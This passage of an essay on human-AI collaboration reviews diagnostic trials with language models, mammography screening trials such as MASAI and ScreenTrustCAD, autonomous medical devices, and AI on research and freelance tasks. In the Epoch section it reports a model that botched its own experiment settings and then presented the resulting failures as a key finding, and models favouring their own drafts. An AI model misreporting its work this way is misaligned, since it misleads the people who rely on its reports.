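| McDuff and colleagues, right diagnosis in top ten | 34% unaided, 44% with search | 52% | 59% | Yes |
| McDuff and colleagues, right diagnosis first | 16% unaided, 24% with search | 25% | 29% | Yes, by less |
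| Everett and colleagues, overall score | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (model first) | 87% | Slightly ahead, not significantly |

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the earlier trial, because the model alone did about equally well in both. They may be right, but 39% of the doctors in the new trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Even with the new design, the model sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

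Language models can also help doctors make treatment decisions. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. This is evidence of augmentation, because doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but synergy would require them to outperform GPT-4 alone as well.

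### Pooling answers instead of choosing between them

The best evidence that people still add something comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study in which no doctor saw a model's answer or decided whether to accept it. The researchers took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors, asked five language models for their own, and used a formula to combine the doctors' and models' lists.

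The formula gives a diagnosis 1 point for being first on a list, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. It weights each list's points by how accurate its source was on a separate set of cases, then adds them up. Suppose the weights are equal, and a doctor ranks pericarditis first, one model ranks a heart attack first, and another ranks pneumonia first. If all three rank a blood clot in the lung second, it gets 1½ points and wins, even though none of them ranked it first.

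Pooling one doctor's answers with one model's gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average doctor. Adding a doctor also improved the combined answer of all five models, which by itself beat 85% of the doctors. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

The gains came from doctors and models making different errors. The models omitted the right diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, usually in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they rarely gave the same wrong answer, while two models did so more often.

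This explains how pooling can work when overriding fails. To override a model well, a doctor must recognise the cases in which it is wrong, whereas pooling requires only that right answers coincide more often than wrong ones. That is likely with tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, because two people who make separate mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong disease. The doctors also answered without seeing the models' lists, so they could not copy a mistake or adjust their answers in a way that counted shared evidence twice. The formula's weights were derived from past cases, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to it.

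Some of the benefit would come from any second opinion. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used the same platform and found that pooled diagnoses from as few as two doctors were more accurate than those of individual doctors. But models make more similar mistakes to each other than a model and a doctor do, so a doctor was a more useful second opinion for a model than her accuracy alone would suggest.

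Pooling also worked in the X-ray experiment. The formula that scored 0.88 combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's predictions, and it beat the AI alone. The same radiologists gained nothing on average when they combined the two themselves. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people who know a formula will combine their reports may exaggerate them to sway the result, but the experiment did not test this.

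Even when a person and an AI answer separately first, the AI alone may do better than the person choosing between their answers. This happened in four of the seven studies of clinicians that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The AI also needs to answer without seeing the person's answer. Everett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an independent analysis, but in the group where doctors answered first, it received their diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of those cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model was probably repeating the doctor's diagnoses, which can be mistaken for agreement.

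Zöller and colleagues mention a possible arrangement that takes less of doctors' time, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies it. A second doctor gives an opinion only when the first doctor and the model disagree. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, each doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 85%, and their errors are independent. The first doctor and the model agree on the right answer in 68% of cases and disagree in 29%. The second doctor settles four fifths of those disagreements correctly, which brings the total to 91%, better than either doctor or the model alone.

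With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same procedure is right only 95% of the time. The doctors lower accuracy because the two of them can outvote the model when it is right. Under these assumptions, the procedure stops helping once the model is right more than about 94% of the time. A weighted formula can avoid this loss by giving the doctors' votes less weight, but then the doctors also contribute less.

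The models that Zöller and colleagues used date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained least from adding a doctor. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a later model, OpenAI's o1, found the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for doctors. Pooling o1's diagnoses with doctors' could still help, since o1 missed a third of the cases. Doctors would catch many of those only if their errors still differ enough from the newer models' errors, and the 2025 results do not show whether they do.

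### What written cases leave out

Almost all of these trials with language models used written cases, so someone had already examined and questioned the patient and decided which facts to include. This removes much of the work in which a doctor might have an advantage, such as noticing that a patient is holding something back. It also removes problems that could mislead a model, such as irrelevant or missing information. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor.

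The platform that Zöller and colleagues used chose cases partly for their educational value, which probably left out many common and easy ones. Individual doctors failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of the cases, far more than expected in ordinary practice. The researchers therefore treat the gains from pooling as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. With easier cases, both the doctor and the model would usually be right, and pooling their diagnoses would change little.

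Scores on written cases also don't measure how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do to a real patient. A mistake that would lead to a harmless blood test loses as many points as one that would lead to an unnecessary operation, so a doctor gets no extra credit for preventing the model's most dangerous mistakes.

Researchers have started to test doctors and models in conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, a model listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. This design brings back the work of gathering information, but the doctor also hears the model's ideas before forming her own. The study found signs that doctors relied on the model too much.

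## Screening programmes and medical AI that works without review

Most of the evidence from real patients comes from radiology. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his less familiar addition that it might take ten.

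The ten years have now passed, and American radiologists are prospering. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Employment in radiology is officially projected to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The workforce is projected to grow until 2055 in a study by the American College of Radiology, cited in OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, the monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The technologists who operate the scanners are also scarce, and the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 short, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), a commentary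 in *Fortune*.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was clearly bad, but the prediction that software would read images better than radiologists has proved more accurate than their salaries suggest. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' laboratory experiment outperformed 78% of the radiologists, and in a Swedish trial an AI reading mammograms by itself led to almost as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists.

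### Why jobs are weak evidence

A hospital can have good reasons to employ a radiologist even if her review does not make the AI's readings more accurate. Rules may require her. Germany's breast screening programme follows a binding national guideline under which two radiologists read every mammogram, so it needs the second one however few extra cancers she finds. Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. If AI alone did the first reading, no qualified doctor would ever see most mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) note in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* that this raises questions about medical responsibility and public acceptance.

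Radiologists' pay also depends on rules. Many American breast radiologists are now paid mainly by relative value units, which measure how much billable work a doctor does. In a podcast covered by Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg suggested that this system, combined with AI that reads images without a doctor, could cause "dramatic shifts in compensation". An insurer's decision about whether to pay for AI readings could therefore suddenly change radiologists' incomes, even if accuracy stayed the same.

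Radiologists also do much besides reading images, such as taking biopsies and deciding which further tests a patient needs. The experts who spoke to CNN attribute the growth in jobs to an ageing population and to doctors ordering more scans. If AI took over a third of all reading while the number of scans rose by half, radiologists would have as much reading as before. One has to look at what happens to patients to find out whether radiologists' review still improves the results.

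### How two radiologists read a mammogram

Double reading is standard in European breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting, where at least two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the programmes described below, double reading without AI found between 4.5 and 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Each reader therefore looks at roughly 160 to 220 mammograms for every cancer the programme finds.

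The second reader is there because radiologists overlook things. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, one of the two readers had rated the mammogram as negative in 23% of screen-detected cancers. But double reading takes twice as many radiologists, and many countries are short of them. Most trials have therefore tested whether AI can take over some of the reading, rather than whether a person can improve on the AI.

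Researchers can't count missed cancers at the time of screening, because only women who are called back have the tests that would reveal a cancer. Researchers instead wait to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next scheduled screening.

### Trials that kept a radiologist on every mammogram

The largest study, PRAIM, removed no readers. It covered 461,818 women at twelve German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two functions of the study's AI, a commercial product called Vara. It labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. Its "safety net" showed an alert when a radiologist rated a mammogram as unsuspicious but the AI rated it as highly suspicious.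 The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures depend heavily on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Some used it for mammograms labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Vara, tested the correction in several ways and found it robust, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

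The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either ordinary double reading or reading with an AI called Transpara, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7% scoring 10, so at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the images themselves.

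| MASAI | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, and sent only seven more healthy women for tests. The interval cancers took two more years to count. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The safer conclusion is that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The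 confidence interval in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The same article reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Each figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, for example 338/(338 + 82). A programme can raise this percentage by finding cancers that would have grown dangerous, but also by finding some that would never have caused trouble. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI caught the other 65 early, fewer cancers should turn up in that group at the next screening. Otherwise, some of the women had treatment they did not need. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours and none of the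 extra non-invasive ones were of the lowest grade.

MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation, since radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists without it and had much less to read. It cannot show synergy, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. The results therefore leave open whether the first readers were essential or the AI did nearly all the useful work.

Other trials have combined AI and radiologists differently. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, kept two radiologists and added an AI that could send more cases to a final review. This could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 in the AI-STREAM trial. A September 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in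 Screening Mammography*, pools that trial with two Swedish ones but advises against using the pooled result because the three trials addressed different questions.

### What happens when nobody reads the mammogram first

ScreenTrustCAD, the other Swedish trial in that review, did include AI on its own. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI from Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case as suspicious, it went to a consensus meeting. Dembrower and colleagues could then work out the results with fewer readers by counting only the cases those readers had flagged.

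| First readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled without having cancer | First readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 111,162 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 55,581 |
| AI only | 246 | 861 | 615 | none |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 111,162 |

When AI was the only first reader, it found four fewer cancers than two radiologists did and led to 768 fewer recalls. At the consensus meeting, radiologists still discussed each of the 3,162 mammograms that the AI had flagged, and they dismissed almost three quarters of them. But no one would have looked at the 94% of mammograms that the AI did not flag.

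In the table, adding one radiologist to the AI led to the detection of 15 more cancers. This is synergy in detection, because a single radiologist cannot have found more than the 250 cancers that two found together. The addition required 55,581 readings and led to 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or about 3,700 readings and 45 needless recalls for each additional cancer. Adding a second radiologist led to the detection of eight more cancers, with about 6,900 readings and 19 needless recalls for each.

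Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs an earlier diagnosis against a healthy woman's worry and extra tests. Many people would accept 45 needless recalls to find one cancer. But a programme could also have found more cancers, with more recalls, by lowering the score at which the AI flags a mammogram instead of adding a radiologist. The trial had set that score for use alongside a radiologist. Showing that the radiologist is worth adding would require a comparison with an AI set to cause the same number of recalls, which the published counts do not allow.

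The trial may also have underrated the AI. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists at the meeting knew that two colleagues had looked at it and found nothing. If AI were the only first reader, they would not have this reason to dismiss its flags, so they would probably recall more women and find more cancers.

PRAIM gives similar evidence for the mammograms that the AI rates as least suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the ones it labelled normal. Compared with screening without AI, detection would have been 16.7% higher, instead of the actual 17.6%, and radiologists would have recalled 15% fewer women. This is a retrospective estimate, because human readers read every woman's mammograms in PRAIM.

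In the group that used AI, the program labelled 154,891 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At an average of 39 seconds per mammogram, that is about 84 hours of one radiologist's reading per cancer. Radiologists found 1,659 cancers among the other 105,848 mammograms, which took an average of 67 seconds each, or about 71 minutes per cancer. Each mammogram had two readers, so both figures double if both readers' time is counted. The first figure does not prove that reading the mammograms labelled normal is wasteful, but a programme with too few radiologists could probably put those 84 hours to better use.

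A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a similar division of work with 31,301 women from 2022 to 2024. Transpara, the AI also used in MASAI, classified the low-risk mammograms as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, and the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The extra cancers must have come from the AI's help with the mammograms the radiologists read, since leaving the others unread could not have found more. The trial shows only that this help more than made up for whatever the AI missed. The abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer adds that the researchers applied ordinary double reading to the same women in parallel, so no one in AITIC depended on the AI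 alone either.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Two of the studies report enough data to count the cancers found for each kind of disagreement. The ScreenTrustCAD figures in the table come from subtracting one reader group's results from another's.

| Disagreement | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: AI labelled it normal, a radiologist was suspicious | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |
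| PRAIM: radiologist saw nothing, AI gave an alert | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38% |
| ScreenTrustCAD: only radiologists were suspicious | 2,840 | 855 | 23 | 3% |
| ScreenTrustCAD: only the AI was suspicious | 1,898 | 87 | 19 | 22% |

The first and third rows are overrides of the AI in the ordinary sense, because it had rated the mammogram as normal and people recalled the woman anyway. In PRAIM, 20 of 1,905 such overrides were right. They did far more harm than good if right and wrong decisions count equally, but they did good overall if finding one cancer is worth more than about 94 needless recalls, before counting the time spent reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, that threshold is about 36.

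These 20 cancers may understate what people could contribute. A radiologist who sees the word "normal" beside a mammogram may look less carefully. Radiologists in the PRAIM control group, who did not see the AI's labels, found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms it had labelled normal. That is about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 where the labels were visible. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, and the two groups were not randomised, so this is only a hint. If the effect is real, showing radiologists the AI's label first led them to miss some cancers they would otherwise have found.

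A much higher share of recalled women had cancer when the recall followed an AI alert. In PRAIM, radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting AI alerts, 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but their counts do not show how often the other reader already suspected cancer.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of those 2,233 alerts, slightly more than half. The consensus meetings in Stockholm dismissed 1,811 of the 1,898 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. Radiologists in MASAI were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously mistaken, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group and did not recall about 400 women. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision, since doing so kept needless recalls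 low.

The radiologists may have been right to dismiss these women, but nobody has published how many of them had cancer. In MASAI, only 82 interval cancers appeared in the whole AI group, so at least about 318 of the 400 dismissed women had no cancer diagnosis before their next screening. That limit is too loose to show that the radiologists were right. Some dismissals are evidently mistakes, with or without AI. In the programme studied in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, women whose mammograms radiologists had discussed and dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had initially cleared.

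A later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD suggests that radiologists dismissed the AI's suspicions too readily. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the consensus meeting recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. These cancer rates would probably have been closer if the radiologists had applied the same standard to both groups. The researchers' alternative explanation is that the AI may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the meeting had little to go on except the AI's score.

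If one in a hundred of the 1,811 dismissed women had cancer, recalling all of them would have found 18 cancers and doubled the number of recalls. That is about a hundred recalls per cancer, close to what the German radiologists accepted when acting on their own suspicions. Follow-up of the dismissed women, which the ScreenTrustCAD researchers planned, could show whether one in a hundred is roughly right. It would be more informative than another comparison of detection rates because it would measure the false overrides directly.

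### Devices that decide without a doctor

Outside mammography, regulators allow a few systems to give results that no clinician checks. The first was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Staff inexperienced in eye imaging took the photographs, and specialists graded separate, more detailed images to establish the correct diagnoses. Abràmoff and colleagues reported that year that the device detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

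The trial required the device to meet minimums of 85% and 82.5%, set in advance, but not to outperform an eye doctor. It still missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to detect. This can be acceptable where the alternative is often no examination, since many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye check. Patients with a positive result or an unreadable photograph go to an eye specialist, and those with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision should not use the device. The device tests for only one disease, so someone it clears may still have glaucoma.

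ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. Radiologists read all the others. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It identified 99% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have correctly reduced the number that radiologists had to read by about 8%. The hospitals' own reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, though radiologists may leave out findings they consider unimportant.

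DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions that might be cancer. It gained European approval in 2025 to work without a doctor's review. The same year NICE, the body that advises England's health service on new treatments, let hospitals use it for three years while they gather more evidence. Patients whose lesions it rates as harmless can be discharged without a dermatologist's review, and dermatologists see the rest. NICE considered DERM about as accurate as dermatologists who work from photographs, but wanted better evidence for people with black or brown skin.

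All of these systems leave suspicious cases to a person, as ScreenTrustCAD did. A doctor can therefore still correct a false alarm, but nobody reviews the cases the machine wrongly clears. The screening evidence supports this division when the machine very rarely misses anything in the cases it clears, because a human reader would find little in them and recall many healthy people. It does not support removing human review of flagged cases, where radiologists dismissed most of the machine's flags and nobody yet knows how often they were wrong to do so.

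AI can't handle some patients. ScreenTrustCAD excluded 2,763 women with breast implants, nearly 5% of those eligible, because nobody had validated the AI for them. In MASAI, the AI failed to produce a score for 368 mammograms. Radiologists have to read these cases, so even a programme that relied on AI alone for everyone else would need an adaptive reserve of radiologists. Its members would see few ordinary mammograms, which might make it hard to train new ones and keep the others in practice, a problem researchers have already reported among endoscopists.

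Somebody must also check that the AI is still working as intended. The Stockholm researchers set their AI's threshold on old mammograms to raise detection by 2%, but in the trial it raised detection by about 6%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI caught more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms in Britain. When the researchers connected it to twelve live screening sites, the new images differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. A radiologist reviewing one mammogram at a time would probably not notice such a shift. It shows up in overall counts, such as a sudden rise in the share of women the AI flags. Dembrower and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no established procedures existed for detecting and correcting such shifts.

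## General-purpose AI in software, research and mathematics

Unlike a program that only reads mammograms, general-purpose AI models write software, plan experiments and prove theorems. When they run as agents, they can use tools and the internet for hours before anyone sees the result. In chess, the advantage passed from people to human-engine teams and then to engines alone over about twenty years, but in open-ended work all three stages seem to exist at once. By late 2026, models matched or beat skilled people at many tasks where a computer can check the answer, while people still did better at tasks that need judgement or knowledge of a particular organisation.

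### Tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

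Those people had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they started each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified to be fair to both sides. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

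The exact horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

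AI also does well in research when someone has already made the goal measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures of small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced these failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. The agents didn't have to work out which failures mattered or how to measure them.

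None of these comparisons includes a team. METR has run trials in which software developers worked with and without AI, but METR (2026) warned in February that this design was becoming less valid. The developers who use AI most were probably missing from the data, mainly because developers now expect so much from it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Other developers said they attempted different kinds of tasks with AI agents. If the keenest users won't work without AI, researchers lose the group they need to measure augmentation.

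METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The newer model produced a large gain, but the study did not measure the gain from having a person involved, since both groups had people. The León match of 1998 had the same limitation.

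### Tasks that people still do better

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results against the requirements it has for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back if an employee had handed it in.

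Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it, though asking why so many answers were blank would have quickly revealed the fault.

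In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability, so a model's general score is a poor guide to how much correction its work will need. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

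The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This somewhat supports Cowen's idea that people could stay useful by judging between programs, because a model that favours its own drafts will be bad at deciding when to replace them.

"None on any task" overstates the human lead. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI can't do will remain. Two models from Anthropic's Claude family, which includes Fable, also performed as well as an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. A contractor knows less than an employee about what Epoch wants, so part of the staff's lead may come from familiarity rather than skill.

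The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

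Choosing what to work on seems to be especially hard for AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article says METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The current rating is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

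*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most careful test of this kind of judgement, has models pick the better of two research proposals. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were for research on AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that strongly confident researchers had scored at least two points apart. Fable 5, the best model, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

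With so few pairs, luck can move a model's score by about ten points in either direction. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but Fable 5's lead over chance may be luck, especially since it was the best of many models. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two other newer models scored near chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on a separate set of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models may give too much weight to how closely each one fits it.

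A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. The test also defines the right answer as whatever researchers preferred. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points each time it disagreed, so *TASTE* can show that models lag behind people but not that they have overtaken them. The researchers were also much less reliable on ordinary pairs, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering.

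Taken at face value, the scores put this task at the stage where chess was before Deep Blue. If a model is right 60% of the time and a researcher 77%, each only names a favourite, and their errors are independent, the researcher should ignore the model whenever they disagree.

### Context, unstated goals and the cost of checking

A chess position contains everything a player needs, and the rules define winning, but most work isn't like that. A café owner who orders a new menu may not mention that half her customers forget their reading glasses, because everyone who works there knows. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still crammed too much into one chart, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one. A person who knows what the request left out can improve the result, even if the model is better at every step the request mentions.

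Missing context may have a large effect. Newsroom America says that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from the company's employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with estimates for METR's tasks, which he bases on the models' general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

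A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, citing OpenAI's figures from June to October, but four months is a short record for judging a growth rate.

AI progress may be getting faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the extra speed comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the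 estimate is right, a person who improves on the machine today may remain useful for far less than the thirteen years Cowen imagined for his reader of medical scans.

Tasks also differ in how much it costs to check an answer. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that agents do best at software tasks that are "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" and don't need many new ideas. One reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding right answers only if they can recognise them. Cheap checking also makes a mediocre model more useful. Suppose a person lets the AI try first, checks the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. Let p be the chance that the AI's work is acceptable and c the time she needs to check it, as a share of the time the job would take her. Her total time, again as a share of doing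 the job herself, is

time = c + (1 − p)

so she saves time only if c is smaller than p.

| Chance that the AI's work is acceptable | Checking takes 1% of the job | Checking takes 10% | Checking takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent at the index's launch) | 98.5% | 107.5% | 147.5% |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | 85.2% | 94.2% | 134.2% |
| 60% | 41% | 50% | 90% |

At Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects, a person saves time on average by trying the AI first if checking its work takes less than about a sixth of the time she would need to do the job herself. This assumes that she never misjudges the work and can't use any part of a failed attempt. In practice, a developer can often repair a failed program in minutes, but she can also approve one with a serious bug.

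For a research proposal, c may be close to 1 or above it, because the only sure way to find out whether an idea works is to do the research. A forecast takes almost no effort to check after the event, but by then it is too late to decide whether to override it. People have kept most of their value in work that is hard to check, where it is also hard to find out whether their overrides are right.

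### What is left for mathematicians
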